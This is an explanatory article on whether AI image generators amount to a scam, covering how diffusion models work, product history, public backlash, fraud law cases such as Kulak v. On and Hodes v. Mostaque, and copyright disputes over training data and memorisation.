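# Are AI image generators a scam? The public backlash against AI-generated images and its evidence

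## The tools and how the complaint against them grew

An image generator, also called a text-to-image model, is a program that makes a picture from a written description or from another picture. The best-known examples are DALL-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image tool inside ChatGPT. The general public gained access to such programs in 2022. Artists objected within months, a much wider public joined them later, and some of these critics call AI image generation a scam.

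A scam usually means a scheme that takes people's money by deceiving them. Critics of image generators use the word more loosely, for four separate charges: that the tools do not do what their makers promise, that companies built them on artists' work without asking, that the pictures deceive the people who see them, and that hardly anyone wants the pictures. One charge can be true when another is false. For example, a tool could work exactly as advertised and still be built on work taken without consent, and people may not want a picture even if it fools nobody.

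### From noise to a picture

Most of the generators that became popular in 2022 are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes it step by step until a picture matching the description remains. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) classifies DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as diffusion models.

The program has to learn to remove noise before it can make anything. Its developers gather a very large number of captioned pictures, mostly from the public web, and these are the training data. The training procedure, which *Text-to-image Diffusion Models in Generative AI* (2023) sets out, adds a little noise to a picture again and again until nothing recognisable is left. After t steps the spoiled picture is

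x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original picture, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. When ᾱ_t is 0.25, for example, the original is present at half strength and the noise at about 0.87. The model receives the noisy picture and estimates the noise in it. Since the training procedure added that noise, it can compare the estimate with the actual noise and adjust the model to do slightly better next time. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that a model trained this way can run the process backwards to produce high-quality pictures from pure noise, though without text to direct it.

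Two further ideas led to Stable Diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that removes noise from a compressed version of the picture instead of from its pixels, because training a powerful model on pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time. The researchers also added cross-attention layers, which let a written description influence each round of noise removal.

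*Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) follows one prompt, the description a user types, through the finished Stable Diffusion system. The prompt asks for "a cute and adorable bunny" in the style of a Pixar character. Stable Diffusion first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a text encoder turns the tokens into lists of numbers. The encoder comes from a model that learned from pictures and text together, so its numbers for "bunny" carry some information about what a bunny looks like.

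Next the program fills a grid with random numbers. A setting called the random seed determines these numbers, so the same prompt can produce quite different pictures when the seed changes. A neural network predicts which part of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of that noise, then repeats the process on the result. *Interactive Visual Learning for Stable Diffusion* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 rounds, a common choice, while Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* uses 30 for a watercolour of an otter.

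The text does its steering inside each round. The network makes one prediction of the noise that ignores the prompt and another that takes the prompt into account, and the program combines them:

noise to remove = generic + w × (prompt-specific − generic)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the generic prediction cancels out. At higher values the program exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, which pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a value of 7 produces a realistic picture close to the prompt, while values of 1 and 20 produce pictures that are hard to make out or overdone. After the last round, a decoder expands the compressed grid into pixels to produce the finished picture of the bunny.

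Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter a lot. When Lee and colleagues compared the prompt with and without the Pixar phrase, the bunny kept its pose, but the phrase made its colours and textures more vivid and cartoonish. The generator doesn't retrieve a stored picture at any step, although the parties to the lawsuits dispute how much a trained network retains of particular training pictures.

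### Generators inside chatbots

This account may fit only some of the tools people use now. In March 2025 OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o, one of the models that ran its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), DALL-E works by diffusion, whereas the newer generator is autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model writes a sentence. The original DALL-E of 2021 also worked roughly this way, but DALL-E 2 switched to diffusion. OpenAI credits the newer generator's autoregressive approach with better handling of lettering and long instructions. The company said in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that the new generator could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight.

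The same announcement includes a generated photograph of a whiteboard with a diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to diffusion and then to pixels. This hints at a mixture of the two methods, but a whiteboard in a sample picture is weak evidence, and OpenAI has not explained the method more clearly since. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers safety tests and the broad sources of the training data but leaves out how the model builds a picture. OpenAI has disclosed that some versions do more than draw. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about the request while making the picture. A claim about what "AI image generators" can or cannot do therefore needs to specify the product and date.

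### The products

OpenAI revealed DALL-E in 2021, and the public could first try it in the middle of 2022, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. By then the available version was DALL-E 2. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion also came out in 2022. Unlike the other two, Stable Diffusion had weights that people could download from its publisher, Stability AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to work. Anyone with them and a good enough computer can run the generator at home and alter it without asking the company. In 2023, Podell, English and colleagues also released the code and weights for a larger Stability AI model in *SDXL*, contrasting their openness with "black-box" rivals.

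From 2025 the large chatbots took over much of the field. Google built image generation into its Gemini model shortly before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*. Google's later generators are called Nano Banana, and Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* dates the second to early 2026. OpenAI released three numbered versions of its image generator that year, the latest in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), dated 4 November.

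OpenAI has meanwhile almost entirely dropped the DALL-E name. It removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its service for software developers on 12 May 2026 and pointed customers to its GPT Image models, according to its *Deprecations* page. A separate DALL-E tool remained in ChatGPT, and Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that OpenAI had set its retirement for 30 August. Notebookcheck complained that several reports had confused the two dates. People still say "DALL-E" for AI pictures in general, but complaints about DALL-E itself now concern a discontinued product.

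Image generators are replaced so quickly that the evidence about them is hard to weigh. OpenAI released gpt-image-2 in April 2026 and has already scheduled its shutdown for February 2027. An experiment takes longer than that to design, run and publish, so many of the pictures in the research literature come from generators that few people would choose today. Findings about picture quality therefore become outdated quickly, though findings about how people react to knowing that a machine made a picture may last longer, since they depend less on how good the picture is.

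### How the complaint grew

Late in 2022 artists protested that the makers of Stable Diffusion and of AI portrait apps were stealing their work and their styles. In 2023 three artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and further lawsuits followed. "Slop", a scornful word for careless AI material, started as online slang around 2022 and passed into general use in 2024 and 2025. *AI slop*, an encyclopedia article, credits the programmer Simon Willison with championing the word early on. In 2026 the mockery spread to AI images seen in public, as people photographed AI-made menus, flyers and posters and shared them as jokes.

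Over these four years, the objections shifted from people who make pictures for a living, who were concerned about the images used to train the generators, largely to people who have to look at the results. When the technology site 404 Media asked its readers for bad examples, it received many, along with some furious comments, and published a selection in *These Are the Worst ChatGPT Flyers You've Sent Us*. One reader had been begging local businesses on Instagram to stop. The criticism has also become more sweeping. In *AI Slop's carnival of (im)possibilities*, Westbrook (2026) observes that writers mostly present such images as an existential threat that kills the internet and speeds up social collapse.

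It is less clear why the flyers appeared when they did. In TechRadar's *AI slop has escaped the internet*, from September 2026, Graham Barlow suspects the poster templates that OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT. But the templates arrived on 8 September, and they can hardly be the whole explanation. One of 404 Media's correspondents, from Altadena in California, described a town already full of AI flyers about eighteen months after the Eaton Fire of January 2025, which dates the letter to around July 2026.

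### Whose interests are at stake

Much of the quarrel becomes easier to follow once four groups are kept apart.

Artists, here including illustrators, photographers and designers, could lose income and control over their work. They object that the image generators were built on work used without consent. Creative Bloq's *Graphic designers are trying to fix people's terrible AI flyers* reports that some designers have responded by redoing small businesses' AI artwork.

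People who make pictures with the tools want the picture they had in mind, cheaply and without a struggle, and they lose money or time if the tools fall short of what the companies promise. Their wishes can directly conflict with those of artists. Generators can imitate some artists when the prompt contains the artist's name, and in 2025 OpenAI made its new generator refuse requests for the style of a living artist, which protects artists but limits what users can make. Users also grow attached to particular tools. In a forum post titled *OpenAI is making a huge mistake by deprecating DALL-E-3*, one user called the replacement "a great model" but still wanted DALL-E 3 back, because the new model could not do what the old one did with a simple prompt for a dragon above a green valley.

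People who see AI-generated images usually haven't asked for them. The images can deceive or annoy them, and reactions vary. TechRadar's *AI slop is taking over the internet* describes Facebook comments on a dreamy landscape, where some viewers insist it is real, others insist it is AI, and a few say it is AI but still beautiful.

People who buy or commission pictures, such as a café owner who needs a menu, a charity with an event to announce or a customer who wants a portrait of a dog, care about price, speed and whether the picture serves its purpose. OpenAI openly seeks their business. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises templates for flyers and product photos. Even people who dislike the result can sympathise with these buyers. The correspondent from Altadena found it hard to criticise organisers who relied on AI flyers, because the events often supported a community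 in which two-thirds of residents were still displaced.

One person may belong to several groups. A café owner, for example, might type the prompt and print the menu without help. The gains and losses still fall unevenly. The owner saves a designer's fee, a designer loses a job, and passers-by see an odd-looking picture of a sandwich in the window. Asking whether "people" want AI images ignores these differences.

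### What people say, what they do and what they know

A stated preference is what people say they like or would do. A woman who tells a pollster that she would never eat at a café with an AI-made menu has stated a preference, as did Barlow when he wrote in TechRadar that AI posters put him off the event they advertise.

A revealed preference is what people show they want by what they make, click on, save or buy. If the same woman walks into that café the next day and orders lunch, her behaviour conflicts with what she told the pollster, but it doesn't prove she lied. She may not have noticed the menu, or there may have been nowhere else to eat. Behaviour is also evidence mainly about the people whose behaviour it is. The 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's tools are strong evidence that users want to make pictures, but very little evidence about whether anyone else wants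 to look at them.

An AI label is a notice telling viewers that a picture was made with AI, such as the line "created with AI" under a design on a greetings-card website. Labels differ from the hidden marks that OpenAI adds to pictures from Images 2.5, which are a record of origin attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the picture itself. Software can detect both marks, but a person glancing at a poster sees neither.

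The label effect is the change in how people judge a picture when they are told AI made it. Suppose a club hangs a watercolour of a harbour and visitors rate it 7 out of 10 on average. The next day the club adds a card labelling it as AI-made, and a similar set of visitors rates it 6. The picture is the same, so the one-point drop, which is the label effect, must come from what the visitors now believe about its origin.

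In a blind test, people judge pictures without being told who or what made them. This is a good way to separate taste from prejudice, but it leaves out the picture's origin, which buyers may reasonably care about. A couple choosing between two prints with the captions covered might pick the AI print, then put it back when they see the caption. Their blind choice would show which picture they found more attractive, but it would not predict which one they would take home.

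## Whether the people who use the tools are cheated

Someone who pays for an image generator and gets nothing usable may reasonably feel cheated. Whether the seller has committed fraud is a narrower question, which courts answer by checking several conditions. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2026), in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*, lists the five that apply in Delaware, where many American companies are registered. Put in terms of a seller and a customer, they are:

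1. The seller made a false statement, usually one of fact.
2. The seller knew or believed that it was false, or was recklessly indifferent to the truth.
3. The seller meant the statement to make the customer act, or hold back from acting.
4. The customer did so because of the statement, and was justified in relying on it.
5. The customer suffered a loss as a result.

The statement must also be material, meaning that it concerns something important to the decision. In the strict sense, a scam is a scheme that meets all five conditions.

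McCormick's case concerned an AI product, though not an image generator. Itzik and Keren-Or On, a brother and sister, ran a company whose only product was a phone app for people with muscle and joint problems. In June 2020 they sent Kevin Kulak a presentation that described the app as a "fully autonomous exercise coach". Kulak lent the company $250,000 and never got it back. Keren-Or On later admitted under questioning that the company had no working product at the time, only a "vision". Itzik On said in his defense that he was "not a technical person", but McCormick held that a reasonable person would at least find out whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions. McCormick also rejected the pair's argument that they had been talking about the future, because the presentation used the present tense and gave no warning that the app was unfinished.

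Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) interprets the decision as a warning that Delaware courts won't always excuse inflated AI claims as puffery, the vague boasting that a sensible buyer doesn't take seriously. Consumer regulators often have less to prove. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can pursue a misleading advertisement without proving intent to deceive.

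### Complaints that resemble fraud

Much of what people call a scam is hype. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), define hype as talking up a product that you supposedly must buy or invest in early to avoid missing out. For example, MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its generator brings a new era of image generation. That claim would be hard to disprove because it is unclear what would count as a new era.

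A product can also simply be poor. In August 2026, TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* described a Reddit thread in which a paying customer complained that Google's Nano Banana 2 had deteriorated and suspected Google of weakening it on purpose. The article's writer, Graham Barlow, thought this was a stretch, since Google had announced no update since February. A customer who is merely disappointed can cancel. Secretly substituting a cheaper model while still advertising the old one would be much closer to fraud, but the thread's only evidence that Google did this is the pictures themselves.

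Other complaints come from people who never bought anything. An illustrator may object that a company trained its generator on her work without consent, and Bender and Hanna describe schoolgirls whose classmates use apps that claim to "undress" a person in a photograph. These are serious harms, but the paying customer may have received exactly what the seller promised. A swindler who uses an image generator to make photographs of a holiday flat that doesn't exist may also have received what was promised, and a better tool makes the fraud more effective.

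### The writers who use the word

The best-known critics who call AI a scam or a con seldom mean that customers pay for pictures and don't get them.

In March 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a passage by Ryan Broderick, who writes about internet culture. Broderick suggested that AI images may already "have become synonymous with scams and fraud". Broderick mainly blames the "millions of pathetic losers" who hope to make quick money with the tools, and argues that AI companies have to outrun them to win ordinary customers, which the cryptocurrency business never managed to do. Broderick also criticizes the product itself, saying that 75% of what text and image generators can do is "useless at best", though the figure expresses Broderick's confidence and isn't based on a count.

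Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make the broader accusation that artificial intelligence itself is a con, "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They say "AI" is a marketing term for a jumble of unrelated technologies, and that it leads people to credit all of them with a humanlike mind. In their book, they count DALL-E among the "synthetic media machines". The deception they describe is mostly about what the technology is and whose work it can replace, and its alleged victims include workers and the public as well as buyers.

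Fraud depends on the seller's state of mind, and the book concedes that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing. When the podcast host Dylan Thomas Doyle asked Bender and Hanna why they had chosen "con" over "hype", Bender said that "hype" doesn't convey enough intention, and that plenty of cynics work alongside the true believers. Hanna added that a con man is trying to get away with something and doesn't much care whether what he says is true. That is close to the reckless indifference in McCormick's second condition. A court would still need a particular false statement and a particular person who lost money by relying on it, and a critique of a whole industry doesn't supply either. In a favourable review, *The ouroboros of hype*, Walters (2025) observes that the book's title implies a confidence trick, but that Bender and Hanna more often write "hype".

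In *The Generative AI Con* (February 2025), the newsletter writer Ed Zitron calls large language models, the technology behind chatbots, one of the most craven cons of the century, but he grants in the next paragraph that they have uses. He argues that the con is the claim that they can support a trillion-dollar industry. He points out that OpenAI burned more than $5 billion in a year, and that Microsoft spent over $55 billion on capital projects in a year while its AI revenue was running at $13 billion. If he is right, the people at risk are mainly investors, and someone who pays a loss-making company for a picture may even be getting a bargain.

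Zitron's record is a reason to treat his claims with some caution. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Dan Luu checked a series of his forecasts and found both their conclusions and their reasoning wrong. For example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Luu also lists Zitron's statements that AI products had barely improved, including one from December 2024 that they had been "trapped in amber for over a year". The essay is about language models, so it doesn't directly test claims about images, but the amber remark would be badly wrong if applied to image generators.

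Molly White, known for her criticism of cryptocurrency, reports in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (April 2024) that she finds AI tools handy for proofreading and small programming jobs, and likens them to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. She thinks critics weaken their case when they dismiss AI outright, because readers who have benefited from it stop believing them. But she objects that its modest usefulness may not justify the electricity, badly paid labour and material taken without consent. She also tested a request from a Microsoft advertisement, in which someone asked the company's Copilot assistant to write the code for a 3D open-world game. She typed in the same request and got the reply that the task was too complex for a single response.

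### What the makers promise

Copilot's reply is the kind of evidence needed to support the charge against image generators. The charge has four premises: sellers promise usable pictures, the tools fail to deliver them, the sellers know this, and customers lose money because they believed the promise. If any of these is false, the customers haven't been defrauded, although they may still have reason to complain.

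There is little doubt that sellers promise usable pictures, but much of their wording is vague. When OpenAI announced Images 2.5 in September 2026, it said the generator was "better at" preserving the subjects of reference photos and that distinctive features were "more likely" to carry through. A customer whose dog comes out with the wrong ears can't prove either statement false. OpenAI made firmer promises too. In the same announcement, it recommended one version of the model for "production-ready campaign creative", and in November it said that Images 2.6 makes pictures 50% faster than before. Speed is easy to measure, and a business that pays for finished advertising pictures can fairly expect to be able to use them.

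### Hands, lettering, instructions and editing

Whether the tools deliver depends heavily on the year. Deformed hands were the most famous fault of the early generators. In 2024, White could still joke about "a person with twelve fingers on each hand" and expect every reader to understand. There is less evidence for late 2026, perhaps because people have largely stopped talking about hands. OpenAI's announcement of Images 2.5 discusses lighting, textures and recognisable subjects but doesn't mention hands, and the customers quoted by TechRadar were unhappy about a flat, cartoonish look. This suggests that bad hands have become much less common, but it is weak evidence and gives no failure rate.

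The evidence on lettering is better. Generators in 2022 typically turned a shop sign into shapes that only resembled letters. In December 2025 OpenAI demonstrated its newer model on a much harder task, drawing a newspaper on a desk with the exact wording and numbers of a supplied article. OpenAI chose that demonstration itself, but International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (November 2026) also reports major gains in readable text, which it calls "long a weakness" of AI image tools.

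Image generators have also become better at following instructions. Early ones often made mistakes when a prompt named several objects or said where each should go. OpenAI had earlier claimed its generator could handle 10 to 20 objects. In the December demonstration, it asked for a six-by-six grid of items, including a steaming dumpling, a mute icon, the letter Z and a Canada goose. International Business Times also cites an independent test of nine generators in which ChatGPT gave the most complete answer to the test prompt and needed the least further explanation.

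Editing may have changed the most. In 2022, a user who liked everything in a picture except the hat usually had to mark the hat and have the program redraw that area, or rewrite the prompt and accept a different picture. Users can now describe the change in a sentence. When Images 2.5 came out, Willison gave it an existing line chart and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully. The result had a legible title, months along the bottom and a scale from 0 to 700 up the side. A raccoon in a lab coat sat in front of the chart, with three books whose invented titles were spelled correctly. This was a single attempt by an experienced user. OpenAI also quotes the head of product at Higgsfield AI, who praises how well the model understands "what not to change", but OpenAI had reason to choose a satisfied customer.

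Blind rankings avoid the problem of hand-picked examples. In these blind tests, voters see pictures that different generators made from the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The votes feed into an Elo score, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a generator that leads another by d points should win this share of their contests:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to International Business Times, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led Artificial Analysis's ranking in September 2026 with 1,339 points, while Google's Nano Banana 2 came fifth with 1,254. With a gap of 85 points, voters should still prefer Nano Banana 2 in about 38% of contests between the two.

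These rankings compare generators only with each other. A picture can win the vote and still be useless to the café owner who needed correct prices. The rankings also don't show how many attempts fail, which matters to a customer with a deadline. Willison, who uses these tools constantly, wrote in the title of a November 2026 post that illustrations AI makes by writing code are more useful than those from dedicated image models.

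The claim that AI image generators don't work was fair in 2022 for anyone who needed an image with a normal hand or a readable headline. It is wrong as a general statement about the leading generators of late 2026, although they still make mistakes and some users find the results ugly.

### What sellers know and customers lose

Sellers certainly know about the faults. OpenAI more or less lists them whenever it releases a new version. When it calls a generator "better at editing only what you've asked for", it implies that the previous one altered other things. But knowing that a product has faults is different from knowing that a claim about it is false. A company isn't lying if it says its generator makes fewer mistakes than the last one and believes this because of its own tests. To show fraud, a customer would need something like Keren-Or On's admission, in which a seller concedes that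 the advertised ability didn't exist at the time.

Loss and reliance are also hard to establish, mainly because customers can see what they are getting. Someone who asks for a picture of a lighthouse finds out within a minute or so whether it looks right, while a buyer of shares may wait years to learn that a company's claims were false. Many people can check the images before they pay. International Business Times reports that ChatGPT offers limited free image generation, with subscriptions from $20 a month, and that testers widely recommend Google's Gemini as the easiest free place to start. A customer who subscribes after trying the free version has relied at least partly on personal experience.

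This argument is weaker for defects that buyers can't easily see. OpenAI says that pictures from Images 2.5 that include real-world information have "more accurate content", but a teacher who orders a diagram of the heart may not notice a mislabelled valve. Buyers also can't tell by looking at a picture whether it might expose them to a copyright claim. A seller who knowingly gave false assurances about accuracy or copyright could defraud even a customer who was happy with the picture.

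### Free models, resold models and investors

Stable Diffusion is hard to call a scam because its users didn't have to pay its maker, Stability AI. Even if the company had wildly exaggerated what the program could do, most disappointed users would have lost only a few hours. Fraud is still possible with a free program, because the fifth condition requires a loss to the victim, whether or not the money goes to the person who lied. Someone who spent $1,000 on a graphics card because of a deliberate lie about the program would have suffered such a loss.

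Suppose a phone app charges $10 a week for pictures from a model that anyone can download for free. The app may still be a legitimate business, even though many customers would feel foolish if they found out. It saves them from installing the software and buying a powerful computer, and the app's owner has to pay to run the model. Selling access to another company's model is also normal business practice. OpenAI, for example, offers its image models to developers to build into their own products.

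The app becomes a fraud if its owner advertises "our own exclusive model", knowing this is untrue, and gains subscribers who would otherwise have used the free version. The lie has to influence the purchase, so a customer who only wanted a quick birthday card and never read the description would have a weak case. A free trial that secretly turns into an expensive subscription could also be fraud, but the deception would be about the bill and would be just as bad if the pictures were excellent.

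AI companies come closest to the legal definition of fraud in their claims to investors, as Kulak's case shows. Investors often can't try the product, and they hand over large sums on the basis of a presentation. Zitron's accusation fits the definition less easily because it concerns forecasts of the industry's future size. A forecast can be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't believe it, but not just because it is wrong or absurdly hopeful.

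The main investor dispute in the history of image generators involves almost the opposite of hype. In July 2023, *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of Stability AI, had sued its chief executive, Emad Mostaque. Hodes accused Mostaque of tricking him into selling his entire 15% stake in the company for $100.

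Hodes brought a case in Delaware in January 2024. Vice Chancellor Laster (2026) summarises the record in *Opinion Addressing Spousal Communications Privilege*. Hodes sold Mostaque 800,000 shares for $80 in October 2021 and another 200,000 for $20 in May 2022, a hundredth of a cent per share. Three months after the second sale, Stability AI raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion based on its image generator. Hodes alleges that Mostaque told him before the first sale that the company would turn to climate change, and before the second that it would support a nonprofit research group. Hodes also alleges that Mostaque was developing the image generator throughout this time and had pitched it to investors at a valuation of $100 million.

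The dispute may well depend on whether Hodes relied on what he was told when he sold his stake. Mealey's *Propriety Of $100 Stability AI Stock Sale At Issue In Delaware Briefing* (2024) reports that Hodes says he reasonably believed statements that the company was worthless. The defendants replied that he had his own reasons for selling and now wanted a windfall. Laster's summary gives both sides some support. If the buyer hid a valuable product, Hodes sold without knowing the most important fact. But he had already decided to leave in July 2021, before the alleged lies, because he thought Mostaque was running the company badly.

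In September 2024 the court dismissed two of Hodes's five claims but let those for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of fiduciary duty go ahead. In June 2026 the parties were still arguing over evidence, and Laster ordered Mostaque to produce one of five disputed text exchanges with his wife, who had also been an executive at the company. Laster made no findings of fact, so the accusation of fraud remains unproven. Waseem, another man who says he co-founded Stability AI, also sued, but Vice reported that his lawyer dropped the case the day it was filed.

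Even a complete victory for Hodes would not show that image generators cheat their users. His case depends on the technology being worth a great deal of money at the time, and on his allegation that Mostaque kept quiet about it.

The charge that the tools don't do what their makers promise therefore fails as a general accusation of fraud, although individual sellers can still lie about their products. The other three charges, about artists' consent, deceived viewers and unwanted pictures, remain open.

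## Whether the tools are built on stolen work

The accusation of theft concerns how companies got their training data. Stable Diffusion is the best-documented example. Stability AI released it with a technical description that named LAION-5B. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes LAION-5B as a dataset of nearly six billion image addresses.

### How a picture on the web became training data

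LAION, a German nonprofit, built the dataset as a list of web addresses and captions, without the pictures themselves. For example, a photographer might sell a photograph of a market stall through Getty Images, one of the largest picture libraries. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explains in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that each picture on Getty's websites has its own page, with the address where the image file is stored and a caption in the "alt text". Alt text is a description in a page's code that software can read aloud to blind visitors.

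A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, saves the code of each page. LAION searched a public archive of these pages for pictures with alt text, a written description in the page's code. It used a model that scores how well words fit a picture to discard the poor matches, and listed the web address and description of each picture that remained. A developer could then download a photograph from its address and train on it. Nobody involved had to ask the photographer or know who the photographer was.

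In 2023, the American illustrator and writer Molly Crabapple helped start an open letter objecting that companies had harvested millions of copyrighted images without their creators' knowledge, consent or pay, and were using the results to replace illustrators. The letter called this "the greatest art heist in history". Others have since made the same complaint. More than 6,000 artists protested when Christie's held an auction of AI art in New York in early 2025, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. The sale still made over $700,000.

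Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers copied artists' works without permission.
2. The value of the image generator comes from those works.
3. The generator's pictures compete with the people who made the works.
4. The generator is therefore a product of theft.

Even if all three premises are true, "theft" is a moral comparison more than a legal description. Theft normally deprives the owner of something, but the illustrator still has her drawing. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that bootleg records were not stolen goods under a federal stolen-property law. Artists who sue AI companies mostly claim copyright infringement, which doesn't require them to have lost the original.

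### Learning and copying

The usual reply to the first premise is that a generator learns from pictures, much as an art student does in museums, rather than copying them. An expert witness in Getty's case, quoted by Taylor Wessing (2025), said that diffusion models "learn the statistics of patterns" that go with certain words. Smith also wrote that Stable Diffusion doesn't store its training data.

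*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) examined a version of Stable Diffusion with 890 million learned numbers and 160 million training pictures, or fewer than six numbers per picture. A single colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The model therefore can't hold all its training pictures, although this average doesn't rule out that it holds a few.

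But the reply concerns the finished model, and the copying happens earlier. A developer has to download a picture before a model can learn from it, whereas an art student can study pictures in a museum without copying them. The first premise is therefore true of a great many pictures, though not all. One exception is a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, the best-known picture that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion. It had a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it under certain conditions.

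### How often a generator reproduces its training pictures

Defenders answer the second premise by saying that generators rarely reproduce anyone's work and that their value lies in general knowledge of how things look, which nobody owns. Nasr and colleagues tested how often generators produce copies.

They looked for the pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, because a model is far more likely to memorise a picture it has seen many times. They used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Since each image starts from different random noise, the 500 should normally differ. If at least ten were nearly identical to one another, the researchers suspected that the model was repeating a training picture. They measured how close two pictures were with this formula:

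distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are matching colour values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced an image at a distance of 0.031 from her portrait. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognisable Obama, but the nearest training pictures were more than 0.3 away, so the researchers didn't count it as a copy.

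"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models", a 2023 paper, reports over a hundred near-identical copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen combined, including photographs of people and company logos. Its headline figure of more than a thousand also includes pictures from small models that the researchers trained themselves. Even if all the copies from the two large generators had come from Stable Diffusion, that would be roughly one for every 3,000 captions tried, and the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. But they also used a strict definition of a copy and didn't search for pictures repeated less often in the training data, so the true number of memorised pictures could be considerably higher.

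Research since these generators appeared in 2022 has mostly examined why copying happens and when it gets worse. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) credits Somepalli and colleagues with showing in 2023 that the wording of prompts strongly affects copying. The 2024 paper also describes an efficient way to recover training pictures from fine-tuned models, which hobbyists make by training a generator further on a small collection, such as one artist's drawings. The method works against models whose weights are public, despite safeguards that operate during generation. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes memorisation to the numbers the text encoder produces from a prompt.

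Outsiders can't easily repeat the 2023 test on the generator in ChatGPT, because OpenAI hasn't published the pictures it trained on. So it's largely unknown how often the leading generators of 2026 copy training pictures.

Getty's lawsuit included watermarks as evidence. Getty puts a grey watermark with its name across the pictures on its websites and removes it only for customers who buy a licence. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced new pictures with a version of that watermark. Although the pictures were not copies, the watermarks showed that the model had been trained on Getty's unlicensed previews.

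Copies are rare, but this doesn't refute the second premise. Even a generator that never reproduced a picture would get its abilities from the training data, and Smith accepted that the data indirectly control much of what Stable Diffusion can do. The rarity of copies shows that the value comes from the collection as a whole. Removing one illustrator's drawings from 160 million pictures would make almost no difference, so it's hard to say how much any one artist should be paid.

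### Style and competition

Few defenders deny the third premise outright. They say competition is allowed because nobody owns a style. An illustrator may legally paint in another's style, and copyright generally doesn't protect the Studio Ghibli look that fans gave their family photographs in 2025.

EVOX Productions has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt, saying its roughly 104,000 car photographs were used for training. In October 2026, the companies argued that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

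The argument holds for style, but not for everything a generator can imitate. Copyright can protect a character such as Darth Vader even in a pose that no film has shown. The argument also doesn't settle the moral complaint. A human imitator needs years of practice and can finish only so many pictures, while a generator trained on an illustrator's work can supply millions of people with pictures in her style.

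### What the courts have decided

In the United States, whether it is legal to copy images to train a generator depends largely on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Competition from the new pictures is therefore legally relevant even when they copy only a style.

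The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued in a brief against OpenAI that AI training has no transformative purpose, meaning that it doesn't put the works to a sufficiently new use, and that AI companies could have bought licences in an existing market. Getty's own image generator, launched in 2023 and trained on its licensed library, gives the second point some support because it shows that at least one product could be built with permission. Getty's June 2026 deal with OpenAI is weaker evidence, since Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, describes it as a display agreement, which doesn't necessarily allow training. Gould also asks whether such deals are fair to artists. A licence from a library doesn't guarantee that its photographers were asked or well paid.

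None of the three main image cases had produced a ruling by mid-October 2026 on whether training an image generator is lawful.

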